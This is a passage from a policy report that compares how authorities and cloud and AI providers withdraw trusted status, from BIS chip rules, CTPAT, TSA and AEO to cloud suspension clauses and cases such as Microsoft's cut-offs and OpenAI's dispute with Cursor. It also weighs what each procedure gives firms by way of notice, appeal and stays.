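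BIS still uses approved status in parts of the chip trade. Factories that make or package advanced chips need a BIS licence for many transfers of them, unless an "approved" or "authorised" company designed the chip. The same review committee keeps the list of approved designers, and section 748.16 repeats the one-sentence withdrawal clause from section 748.15. Under section 748.16, a designer that can no longer follow the rules must also ask BIS to remove it from the list.

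Under the November rule, designers headquartered outside a set group of countries cannot qualify for the "authorised" category. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for firms in Israel in particular, unless BIS has already approved them individually. Like Samsung, these designers have no fault to correct, but they were not given the 120 days that Samsung received.

| Change of policy | Who is affected | Time to adjust |
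|---|---|---|
| VEU revocations, 2025 | Foreign-owned chip plants in China | 120 days to obtain licences |
| Data-centre control, November 2026 | Data centres already providing significant computing power to companies from embargoed countries | 90 days to obtain a licence |
| Limits on "authorised" designers, November 2026 | Designers outside the set group of countries, unless already approved | None, according to Holland & Knight |
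| New chip-export rules generally, November 2026 | Shipments already on their way at publication | 30 days to arrive |

The time allowed seems to depend less on how blameless the firms are than on how much disruption a sudden stop would cause. Bargaining power also seems to matter, since two of South Korea's largest companies got the longest period. Both explanations are guesses from four examples, and BIS has not explained how it sets the period.

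BIS can also act against individual companies. The November rule lets it inform a party by letter that specified items pose an unacceptable risk of ending up in the restricted use, and the party then needs a licence. For a firm that could previously ship freely, this has much the same effect as an emergency withdrawal.

Data centres have a stronger legal argument against the new rule than the chip plants had against theirs. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule, and notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the 90-day licences would lift. *Dart* allowed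 a court to hear a claim that an agency had exceeded its statute, so an operator that loses access to chips under this rule may get a court to hear its case, while Samsung probably could not.

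## How cloud providers and AI developers cut off customers today

BIS can stop chips from reaching a data centre, but the company that runs the data centre usually decides whether a particular customer may use them. It decides privately, under a contract it usually wrote. Constitutional due process does not bind private companies, so a customer that loses access has to rely on the contract and any legislation that covers the provider.

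### What the contracts allow

As worded, Google Cloud's terms of April 2026 let Google suspend a customer immediately for violating its acceptable use policy. Under one clause, if Google learns of a violation, it asks the customer to correct it and may suspend service if the customer hasn't done so within 24 hours. But a separate clause, which expressly overrides that one, lets Google suspend a customer immediately for breaching any of the contract's restrictions, and one of those restrictions bans using the service in violation of the same policy.

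Google can also suspend a customer immediately to protect its infrastructure or other customers, to deal with a suspected intrusion, or to comply with the law. It promises to lift the suspension once the cause is resolved and, if the customer asks and the law allows it, to explain the reason.

According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, Google changed its terms in September 2026 so that it can end a contract immediately if it reasonably decides that the customer's breach can't be cured. Previously, it had to allow 30 days. The new terms also let Google suspend customers who pay by bank transfer if it reasonably thinks they might not pay, even if they haven't missed a payment.

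Amazon's cloud business, AWS, may suspend a customer as soon as it gives notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk, could harm other customers, could be fraudulent or could expose anyone to liability (AWS 2026). The liability ground would cover almost any legal dispute. Older wording, preserved by ConductAtlas, required only that AWS "determine" that a ground existed. Under the current wording, a customer can argue in court that the determination was unreasonable, but probably not before the suspension has harmed the customer's business.

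| | Google Cloud, April 2026 | AWS, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before suspension | 24 hours to correct a policy violation, with broad exceptions | None |
| Reasons | On request for an immediate suspension, unless the law forbids it | No express duty |
| End of suspension | When the cause is resolved | No express promise; AWS may terminate if the problem remains after 30 days |
| Termination without any ground | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice |
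| Stored data after termination | Access generally ends | 30 days to retrieve it, with important exceptions |
| Appeal | None in the suspension clauses | None in the suspension clauses |

Both companies can end a contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, so the listed grounds mainly protect a customer from losing access sooner. A provider that doubts its evidence can give 30 days' notice without disclosing its suspicions.

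The treatment of stored data may matter even more to an AI developer, whose files could include a half-trained model that cost millions of dollars. AWS normally gives a former customer 30 days to retrieve its data if it has paid its bills. It doesn't promise this when it terminates a contract for cause, or to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities". A customer that did nothing wrong could therefore lose the guaranteed 30 days because an official made a request, even without a court order. AWS tells customers to keep their own backups, which is good advice but expensive at this scale.

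Microsoft's standard terms are somewhat more favorable to customers. Microsoft promises reasonable notice unless it believes it must suspend the customer immediately, and says it will suspend only as much of the service as is reasonably necessary. It normally keeps a former customer's data available for 90 days.

A customer that proves a suspension was wrongful may still recover very little. AWS and Google exclude liability for lost profits and generally cap damages at what the customer paid for the affected services in the previous 12 months. In the *Mathews* formula, *L* may be enormous for the customer, but the provider bears only a small part of it. A provider that keeps serving a sanctioned or dangerous customer may face fines and bad publicity. That gives it a financial reason to suspend first, although it loses the customer's fees when it does.

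The largest customers can negotiate better terms. Reflection AI, a start-up that builds open-source models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029, according to OODA Loop's *SpaceX signs computing power deal with open source AI startup Reflection*. After the first three months, either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice. That is three times the standard notice period, but Reflection can still count on only 90 days of computing power at a time under a contract that runs for three and a half years.

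Cloud providers do little to verify most customers. AWS ordinarily asks for a valid email address and a means of payment. The rules are stricter in China, where local companies operate the AWS regions. Western Cloud Data, which runs the Ningxia region, requires a business licence or government identity document on request and may restrict, suspend or terminate an account that fails the check. Sinnet, which runs the Beijing region, gives a customer two business days to remove prohibited content before it acts. Its written terms give customers more time to fix a problem than Google's do.

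### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Much of the data was in the Netherlands. Microsoft had announced in May that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a new review.

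On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled a set of services, including some cloud storage and AI services, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account, and that Microsoft did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

Microsoft reached this conclusion without reading the customer's files. Smith said the company had respected the ministry's privacy and relied on its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages. The evidence included the ministry's use of AI services and the amount of storage it used in the Netherlands. A provider can often learn from such records how much a customer uses and where, but the purpose is much harder to determine. In this case, journalists had already reported what the ministry was using the services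 for, with help from sources inside Microsoft and the Israeli military.

Microsoft told the ministry of its decision before announcing it, apparently by a few days. But the customer effectively had seven weeks' warning, because the Guardian's story and the new review were both public. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the story. The surveillance programme may therefore have continued without Microsoft after the cut-off. A faster suspension might have prevented the move, but Microsoft would have had to act before checking the newspaper's report.

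Microsoft left the ministry's other services in place, including cybersecurity work. This resembles a partial suspension, although Microsoft announced no way for the ministry to regain the services it lost and does not appear to have restored them.

### Nayara's eight days

On 18 July 2025 the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner that is 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara because of the sanctions, not because of how Nayara had used its products. Employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts.

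Nayara said it had received no warning and could not reach its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full. It went to the Delhi High Court and argued that neither American nor Indian law required an American company to enforce European sanctions against an Indian one. Microsoft restored the services by 30 July, before the court ruled, and said it was in discussions with the EU about continuing to serve the company.

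Microsoft had more reason for caution than Nayara acknowledged. EU sanctions bind companies established in the EU and also apply to business done there, and Microsoft runs much of its international business through Irish subsidiaries. Its lawyers might well have needed a few days to work out which services it could still supply, but they could perhaps have done that before the company switched off the email of a refinery that supplies a large part of India's fuel.

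Contracts generally let a provider act on its own view of the law in such cases. Google, for example, may terminate immediately if it "reasonably believes" continuing would be illegal. A customer that proved the belief wrong would still have to show that it was unreasonable. As with Seko, the provider backed down quickly, so there is no ruling to guide the next dispute.

### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a popular tool for writing software with AI models from several developers. According to Shah and Kalia, SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's rival xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August.

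Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, citing earlier breaches by companies that Elon Musk controlled. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*, he had testified that xAI used the output of OpenAI's models to train its own, a practice called distillation.

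OpenAI did not accuse Cursor itself of anything, and wrote that it had enormous respect for the team. Like Samsung's chip plant in China, Cursor was losing its access because of who owned it. The evidence was stronger in Cursor's case, since its new owner had a record of breaking OpenAI's terms. But OpenAI also had commercial and personal reasons to be suspicious, because it competes with xAI and had just spent a year in court against Musk, whereas CBP does not compete with shipping companies.

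OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, which it described as the longest its contract allowed. The contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control. That limit may have been 90 days, since the proposed end date was exactly 90 days after SpaceX completed the purchase, but neither company has published the clause. OpenAI kept existing models available during the notice period but refused to supply new ones. This was already a partial suspension, because the customer's rivals would get each new model as soon as it was released.

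The consequences for Cursor were fairly mild. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI models accounted for only about 5 per cent of user traffic, according to Business Today's *OpenAI vs Elon Musk*, and Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models on Cursor. Developers could also connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor, but this would not have covered autocomplete or background agents, and heavy users might have paid more, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*.

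The shutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement under which the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and also get the newest ones, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the reversal was partly due to technical progress by the two teams.

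OpenAI said the agreement put stronger protections on the use of its models and their output, but it has not explained what those protections are. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms. The protections may work like a corrective action plan and directly address the risk of distillation. Or the companies may simply have decided that they would make more money together. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock-market listing, and no public information rules that out.

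A long notice period was useful here because it left time to negotiate, and developers never lost access to the older models. It would have been much less suitable if OpenAI had found Cursor copying its models, because Cursor would have kept its access for another eleven weeks.

### Vetted access for cybersecurity work

Security researchers who have passed an AI developer's identity check are probably the closest existing equivalent to verified compute customers. AI models often refuse to help find or exploit software weaknesses, because attackers and defenders would ask for much the same help. Vetting lets the developer relax those refusals for people it has some reason to trust.

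OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could ask their OpenAI representative to approve a whole team. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invitation-only tier. At the time, OpenAI's systems could redirect suspicious requests from its strongest coding model to an older one. Legitimate users could regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity.

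In April OpenAI added more levels of access and offered users at the highest level GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse fewer security requests and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI followed this with a limited release of GPT-5.5-Cyber and a partner programme for security companies, according to NeuronFeed's *SpaceX signs $6.3 billion AI compute deal with Reflection*.

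In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, for which it chose a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, to find flaws in important software. Later that month it opened a Cyber Verification Program. Security professionals can apply to the program if Anthropic's safeguards block legitimate work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to try to break into its systems.

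These programmes give users access to a model's abilities, whereas a verified compute customer would get access to processors. A developer can watch its users' requests and refuse a bad one, but a provider that rents out processors may see only how many the customer is using. OpenAI warned that it might limit its most permissive models where it could not see how people used them, such as when a customer had arranged for OpenAI not to keep records of the customer's requests. A vetted user therefore gives up some privacy in return for easier treatment, as a CTPAT member does.

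A developer can remove a user's extra permissions or close the account entirely. A penetration tester who loses only the extra permissions gets more refusals but can still use the model for everything else. Closing the account might stop unrelated work across a whole company. Removing the permissions would usually be enough for a tester who failed to show that a client had authorised a test, while someone who had written ransomware should lose the account as well.

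The developers have published far more about how customers qualify for trusted status than about how they lose it. Withdrawal seems to fall under the developers' general terms. OpenAI can suspend or close an account if it determines that the user broke its rules or could cause harm, and the user can appeal to its support team. In its commercial terms, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. Neither company's terms guarantee vetted users a hearing beforehand or continued access during an appeal, even though these users have disclosed more about themselves than ordinary users have.

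### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic's transparency hub gives some idea of how often such appeals succeed. It reported about 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals for July to December 2025. About 3.6 per cent of bans led to an appeal and 3.3 per cent of appeals succeeded, so Anthropic reversed roughly one ban in 850. OpenAI's threat reports mostly describe banned accounts case by case and do not give comparable totals.

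It would be easy to conclude from these figures that only 0.12 per cent of Anthropic's bans were mistakes. But a mistaken ban appears in the count only if the user appeals and the reviewer then recognises the mistake. Let *e* be the share of bans that are wrong, *a* the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and *d* the share of their appeals in which the reviewer finds the mistake. If every reversal corrects a real mistake, the share of all bans that Anthropic reverses is *e* × *a* × *d*. The published figures fix that product at 0.12 per cent, but they are compatible with very different values of *e*:

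| Wrongly banned users who appeal (*a*) | Mistakes the reviewer finds (*d*) | Wrongful bans (*e*) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 90 per cent | 0.26 per cent, or about 3,800 accounts |
| 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 2.3 per cent, or about 34,000 accounts |
| 2 per cent | 25 per cent | 23 per cent, or about 340,000 accounts |

The last row is probably far too pessimistic, but it is consistent with the published totals. Many people who lose a free account will open another or switch to a rival rather than appeal. Those who do appeal may not know what they are accused of, and the company that banned them also judges the appeal. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court was similarly cautious about reversal rates.

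The totals also mix different kinds of customers. A spammer may open thousands of accounts that nobody would expect to win an appeal, so the overall error rate could be low even if the rate among paying companies were much higher. Anthropic could learn more by having someone who did not know the original decision review a random sample of bans, including unappealed ones. If the reviewer found 20 mistakes in a sample of 1,000, the error rate would be about 2 per cent, however many users had appealed. Separate figures for businesses and vetted users would also help.

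### The EU's duty to give reasons

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting provider to give a customer a "clear and specific" statement of reasons when it restricts or ends their service or account because information they provided is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the law or contract term the provider relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision.

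This duty covers cloud hosting, because the Act defines hosting as storing information at a customer's request and its preamble names cloud computing as an example. AWS must therefore give a customer in the EU reasons for a restriction, even though its contract does not promise them, and Google must sometimes give reasons without being asked. But the reasons are due only when the restriction begins, so the Act gives the customer no right to be heard beforehand.

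The Act also gives cloud customers fewer ways to challenge a decision to cut them off than it gives users of online platforms. Its rules on internal complaints and out-of-court settlement apply only to platforms, which store information and spread it to the public, as social networks do. A company that rents out servers is usually not a platform in this sense. A small shop suspended by a social network may therefore have a better right of appeal than an AI developer that loses access to thousands of processors.

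It is less clear whether Article 17 covers suspensions for suspicious use of computing power. The reason for a suspension plainly concerns information if the customer stored stolen model weights, but not if a training run looks too large or the customer has changed owners. Those reasons concern what the customer is doing or who it is. The customer could argue that its code and data are information too, but a court might well decide that the provider had objected to something else. The article does not cover suspensions for unpaid bills.

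The Act would probably not have helped the customers in any of the three disputes above. It protects customers established or located in the EU, so it excludes Nayara and the Israeli defence ministry, even though the ministry's data was stored in the Netherlands. OpenAI objected to Cursor's new owner, and supplying a model may not count as hosting.

Another EU law, the Data Act, may be more useful to a business that needs its files back. It applies to data-related terms that one company imposes on another without negotiation. Such a term is presumed unfair, and so not binding, if it stops the customer from getting a copy of its data within a reasonable time after the contract ends. A European customer could use this rule against AWS if AWS closed its account for cause and then refused to let it retrieve a half-trained model. AWS could answer that under its terms it only declines to guarantee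 30 days of access, and that it had told the customer to keep a backup.

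## How the procedures compare on speed, notice and appeal

A cloud customer has fewer procedural rights than a firm in most of the public programmes, although a Validated End-User has hardly more than a cloud customer. The table compares the rules as of late 2026 and leaves out practices that officials follow only by custom.

| | Grounds | Fastest possible loss | Ordinary notice | Time to reply beforehand | Does an appeal stay the decision? | Deadline for the appeal decision | Fallback |
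|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTPAT | Failure to meet any requirement; false information during validation | At once | "Appropriate protections", undefined | None fixed | No stay in the statute | 180 days from filing | More inspection |
| TSA approvals | Operation contrary to security and the public interest | On receipt of an emergency notice | Written facts and charges | 15 days | Not automatically; the firm may request a stay | 15 days after the head of TSA receives the petition | A forwarder stops sending air cargo; a site stops screening |
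| EU air cargo status | The authority is no longer satisfied that the site complies | On withdrawal; the EU database shows it within 24 hours | National law | National law | National law; in Germany usually yes, unless the office orders immediate enforcement | National law | A consignor's goods need screening; an agent can no longer certify cargo |
| AEO status | Failure to meet a condition | On receipt, if a security threat or fraud inquiry rules out a hearing | Written grounds | 30 days | Only if there is good reason to doubt its legality or a risk of irreparable damage | "Prompt", with no number of days | More inspection, fewer simplifications |
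| VEU status | None stated for chip plants | On any date BIS chooses | None required; 120 days in 2025 | None | No formal appeal against removal from the list | None | Suppliers apply for licences |
| Private cloud contracts | Breach, security or legal risk; no reason needed with 30 days' notice | At once | Google allows 24 hours to correct some violations; AWS gives no advance warning | None beyond that | No appeal in the suspension clauses | None | Another provider, perhaps without the stored data |

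The AEO row describes the 2013 Customs Code. Its replacement has entered into force, but member states have 12 months to implement it in full, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches customs overhaul with new data hub and single entry point*.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has a general appeals procedure, but it does not cover the removals in the VEU row. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review* gives anyone directly harmed by an administrative action 45 days to appeal to the under secretary, who may allow an informal hearing and must give a written decision with reasons "within a reasonable time". The procedure excludes changes to a regulation, and the list of validated end-users is part of one. BIS removed the three chip companies by amending that list, so they had no formal appeal, although they could ask BIS to put them back at any time.

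The exclusion may not cover every action BIS can take against a validated end-user. If BIS suspended a firm by letter without changing the list, the firm could argue that the suspension was an ordinary administrative action and so open to appeal. The appeal would still go to the head of the agency that had suspended it, unless he delegated the case.

### Counting the days

Suppose a forwarder and a CTPAT member both lose their status on 1 March, and each takes all the time allowed to appeal. The forwarder petitions on 16 March and should have a decision by 31 March, 30 days after losing its status. The CTPAT member files on 30 May and may wait until 26 November for a decision, 270 days after losing its status. In a false-information case, the member has only 30 days to file, so the total falls to 210 days.

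Firms that appeal on the first day can wait 15 days for a decision under TSA's rule and 180 under the CTPAT statute. The TSA figure assumes that the designated official passes on the petition immediately and that nobody extends a deadline. It also excludes the notice stage, when the forwarder can normally keep working.

There is no equivalent total for an AEO, because EU law sets no number of days for an appeal. BIS's under secretary also has no fixed deadline and must only decide within a reasonable time. The under secretary does not ordinarily accept submissions more than 30 days after an appeal arrives, so a firm must usually finish its case within 75 days of the original notice.

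In all these programmes, deadlines are stricter for the firm than for the authority. A forwarder that petitions on day 16 without an extension may lose its right to reconsideration. TSA can extend its own deadlines, and the CTPAT statute provides no remedy for a late decision. A firm working out how long its cash will last should therefore treat 30 or 270 days as an estimate.

The day counts are also a poor measure of harm. A forwarder that handles only air freight loses 30 days' revenue if it shuts for 30 days. A CTPAT member suspended for the full 270 days would lose as much if its revenue fell by about 11 per cent throughout, or by 33 per cent if the suspension ended after the usual 90 days. A large shipping line is unlikely to lose nearly that much, but a small trucking firm with one or two customers who insist on CTPAT might. So CTPAT's slow appeals probably do less damage to most firms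 than a month's closure does to a forwarder.

### Acting first, and what follows

In all six systems, a firm can lose its status without first getting a hearing, although AEOs are relatively well protected because customs can do this only for one of a few listed reasons. CTPAT members, TSA-approved firms and AEOs can all contest the decision afterwards, but a validated end-user may have no formal appeal, and the suspension clauses in the standard cloud contracts don't provide for one.

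TSA's rule for aircraft repair stations follows the same pattern as its emergency withdrawals. If TSA finds that a station poses an immediate security risk, it notifies the FAA that the station's certificate must be revoked, according to the text on FindLaw. The station receives an unclassified explanation and has 20 days to petition for reconsideration.

Both TSA procedures require the agency to give reasons even when it acts without warning. Giving reasons takes little time, because an official who has decided that a firm is dangerous must already have some facts in mind. The need for speed can justify taking away Seko's status before hearing from the company, but it hardly justifies taking another 25 days to send the details.

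An AEO normally gets two chances to argue its case. The *Tax and Duty Manual* from Revenue, Ireland's tax and customs authority, treats the right to be heard before a decision as additional to the right of appeal. A forwarder also gets two chances under TSA's ordinary procedure, but only the second in an emergency.

### Stays and repairs

A firm rarely keeps its trusted status while it appeals, except under the German and EU customs rules in the table. BIS can grant a stay in appeals that it accepts, but it must first allow a response, and its rule sets no test for granting a stay.

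American agencies allow more delay for less drastic orders. TSA's rules for surface transport, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Amendments required by TSA*, let an operator delay an ordinary change to its security programme by petitioning at least 15 days before the change takes effect. Screening facilities have a similar right. This may be because an operator with a stay continues under a programme that TSA has already approved, whereas a forwarder with a stay continues to do what TSA has just found unsafe. That doesn't justify refusing every forwarder a stay, because TSA could attach conditions, such as a second check on every shipment.

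Suspended parties usually regain their status by fixing the problem, as under CTPAT, the AEO rules and Google's terms. An AEO that customs suspended for lack of evidence can also regain its status simply because the suspension period ends.

After a revocation, a firm often has to wait to regain its status, even if it repairs the fault quickly. TSA normally bars it for a year. A CTPAT member may wait a year or longer, and an AEO usually has to wait three years before applying again. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 952/2013* (2013), customs then ordinarily has 30 days to accept the application and 120 more to decide, so a firm that repaired its fence in a week could be without AEO status for almost three and a half years.

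The rules are much less favorable to a validated end-user than they look. They contain no waiting period, and the committee has 30 days to decide once a complete application has gone to its member agencies, according to CustomsMobile's *End-User Review Committee Procedures*. But the committee can pause the 30-day period while it waits for more information, and a fast decision would do little for Samsung while the policy stays the same.

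### Does a harsher fallback bring more process?

It seems fair that a firm with more to lose should get more protection. CTPAT and TSA roughly do this. A forwarder that may have to stop work under TSA's rules gets much firmer guarantees than a CTPAT member, which can keep importing.

The pattern does not hold once the other programmes are included. An AEO faces one of the mildest consequences if it loses its status, yet it probably has the strongest protection. Customs can postpone a revocation for up to a year in exceptional cases where the firm's legitimate interests require it, while a forwarder gets no time to wind down. A chip plant that loses VEU status cannot receive controlled equipment until its supplier has a licence. This is harsher than extra inspections, but the rules give the plant no right to reply. A cloud customer may lose a partly trained model, and its contract may not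 provide for an appeal.

Differences in the law explain much of the variation between these procedures. In the EU, the right to be heard applies to adverse decisions generally, so an AEO does not have to prove that its loss is severe to get a hearing. An American firm must first find a legal basis for a hearing, and validated end-users and cloud customers have the least to rely on.

The danger of waiting also matters, since a forwarder's next shipment could contain a bomb. But that danger can't explain why the chip plants had no right to answer, because BIS gave them 120 days, which was plenty of time for a response.

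Individual licences, the fallback when VEU status is lost, come with more procedure than the status itself. BIS does not exclude licence refusals from appeal, so a supplier refused a licence for one machine can appeal within 45 days and receive written reasons. These appeals are a poor substitute for an appeal over the status, though, because BIS has already announced that it will refuse licences for upgrades.

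The same fallback can also become harsher when the threat level rises. Under the U.S. Code, the benefits for the highest tier of CTPAT members may include faster release of their cargo at American ports "during all threat levels". A suspended importer might hardly notice losing this benefit in a quiet month, but after a terrorist attack, when officers are holding everyone else's containers, the loss could force it to close a factory. CBP will also be most anxious about security then, so the firm may have more to lose when CBP is less willing to wait for its answer.

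Someone who loses one status can also lose another. TSA accepts the check for CBP's FAST programme in place of its own check for workers who handle air cargo. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, that clearance expires on the day the worker's FAST credential is revoked "for any reason". A truck driver who loses his credential over a problem at the Canadian border may therefore lose unescorted access to cargo at an airport, although TSA has made no finding against him. He can presumably apply for TSA's own check, but he may be out of work while he waits.

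Firms face a similar risk under EU customs law because, subject to national law, customs need not hold a second hearing when a decision only implements an earlier one on which the firm was heard. A firm with several permits that depend on its AEO status should therefore defend all of them in the 30 days it has to respond.

### How fast authorities actually act

Authorities often act much more slowly than their rules allow. CBP can pause a member's benefits at once, but it took about two years to suspend the air carrier in GAO's audit, and it suspended Seko about ten months after first requesting its documents. Microsoft cut off Nayara four days after the EU sanctioned it, but took 50 days to act after the Guardian's report on Unit 8200. Microsoft knew from the sanctions list which customer to consider cutting off, but after the Guardian's report it had to find out what the customer had been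 doing.

Most of the delay in these slower cases came before the decision, when no rule required the authority or company to wait for a reply. If CBP had been required to give the air carrier 30 days' warning, the two-year delay would have grown by about 4 per cent. Notice can therefore add relatively little delay when an authority has been slow to investigate or decide. It is much more harmful when the authority discovers an attack in progress, because 30 days may be most of the time available to stop it.

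This comparison has limits, because GAO highlighted the carrier as a failure and news organisations rarely report smooth suspensions. There is also little public evidence on how long customs takes to suspend an AEO, or how often TSA uses its emergency power.

Appeals can also move faster than the rules require. CBP conditionally reinstated Seko eight days after the company asked it to reconsider, although Seko had threatened to sue by then. CBP and TSA do not seem to publish how long their appeals take, so a firm cannot easily tell whether to plan for an appeal of eight days or one of 270 days.

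## Applying these rules to a verified compute customer

No American law yet gives compute customers a verified status, so none sets out how to take it away. The closest attempt is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would require cloud providers to check the identity of their foreign customers and would allow the government to cut off some of those customers.

### The 2024 proposal on customer identification

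The proposal covers "infrastructure as a service", in which a company rents out processors, storage and networks and customers run their own software on them. Each American provider would have to write a customer identification programme. Under the text in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider would collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logs in from. It would also have to identify every beneficial owner, meaning an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns or controls at least 25 per cent of it.

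If the provider establishes that the customer and all its beneficial owners are American, the rest of the rule does not apply to that account. A foreign customer with something to hide has a reason to claim American owners, because a provider that believes the claim will stop checking.

The proposal covers losing an account in much less detail than opening one. A provider's programme should set out what happens when the provider cannot form a reasonable belief about who a customer is, including when to refuse an account, how far the customer may use it while checks continue, and when to close it. Commerce's examples of limits during those checks, restricted permissions and closer monitoring, would both work as interim measures. The programme should also cover "redress" for customers the provider could not verify, but the provider decides what that redress is, how long it takes and whether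 the customer is told the reasons. One provider could have a senior employee review the case within two days, while another offers only a web form.

The government would get a separate power to impose "special measures", which the National Law Review (2024) describes as prohibiting or restricting access to American cloud services. Commerce could target particular foreign persons or a whole foreign jurisdiction, so a customer with a perfect record could lose access because of its country. In the preamble, the Department of Commerce (2024) wrote that it had looked to the procedures of the Treasury's sanctions office, among other sources. That office normally gives no warning before imposing sanctions, and the target can petition for removal afterwards. If Commerce did the same, emergency withdrawal would be the normal procedure for special measures.

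Providers could apply for an exemption from the identification requirements. Arnold & Porter (2024) says the Secretary of Commerce would consider whether a provider had an effective programme for deterring abuse of its services and cooperated with investigations. An exempt provider would in effect hold trusted status itself, with lighter duties in return for good security practices. It would presumably worry about losing that status, and could easily make itself look vigilant by dropping customers it had doubts about.

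The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, wanted the industry to vet such deterrence programmes before Commerce imposed any rule. It also complained that Commerce had set too few standards for a "risk-based" identification programme. Vague standards also hurt customers, because a provider unsure how much checking is enough will tend to close accounts to be safe.

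Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA lists it as not enacted. It rested on two executive orders. In January 2025 President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's order on AI, which was the basis for the part on reporting large training runs. The customer checks come mainly from an order Trump issued in January 2021, so Commerce could still finalize them.

Egan and Heim (2023) had proposed customer checks specifically for AI a few months earlier, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Their proposal had four steps. One was to set a threshold of computing power that would change over time, so that the scheme covered only developers of the most advanced models. Another was to have providers keep records and report high-risk entities to the government. The other two were to build the government's capacity to run the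 scheme and to bring other countries into line with it. The four steps do not include a way for customers to correct a wrong report, which a scheme that relies on reports needs.

### What the chip rules mean for a customer

The November 2026 rule on remote access, already in force, addresses the same problem through chip exports. An exporter of advanced chips must be able to show how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another embargoed country owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't supply this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight. One customer's false ownership declaration can therefore endanger the data centre's supply of chips, so the operator has a strong reason to drop that customer quickly.

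The customer has hardly any part in the procedure. The exporter or the data centre applies for the licence, and BIS can suspend or revoke it without notice under *§ 750.8 Revocation or suspension of licenses*. A data centre operator that already served restricted customers above the limit has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). If the operator drops a customer instead, the customer could try to appeal to BIS. But BIS accepts appeals only from someone its action affects "directly", and it could answer that the data centre, rather than BIS, closed the account.

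A customer has something more definite to challenge when BIS names it. Under eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*, BIS can issue temporary denial orders to prevent an imminent violation. BIS may also consider adding foreign persons involved in evading the new rule to its Entity List, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Companies on that list generally cannot receive controlled American goods without a licence.

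A bill in Congress would let BIS control the customer's remote access itself, by issuing licences for it and penalising people who went without one. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. The bill will lapse if the Senate doesn't act before this Congress ends in early January 2027. It could help customers in one respect, because a customer that needed its own licence could appeal a refusal directly.

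### Whether the provider or the government decides

The Constitution limits what a government may do to a customer, so a customer's rights depend partly on whether a government made the decision. Two Supreme Court cases about electricity show how much this can matter.

In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a private company in Pennsylvania cut off a woman's electricity over unpaid bills. She argued that due process entitled her to notice and a hearing first. The state regulated the company heavily and had on file the terms that let it disconnect customers, but the Court held that the disconnection was not the state's act, because the state had not ordered it.

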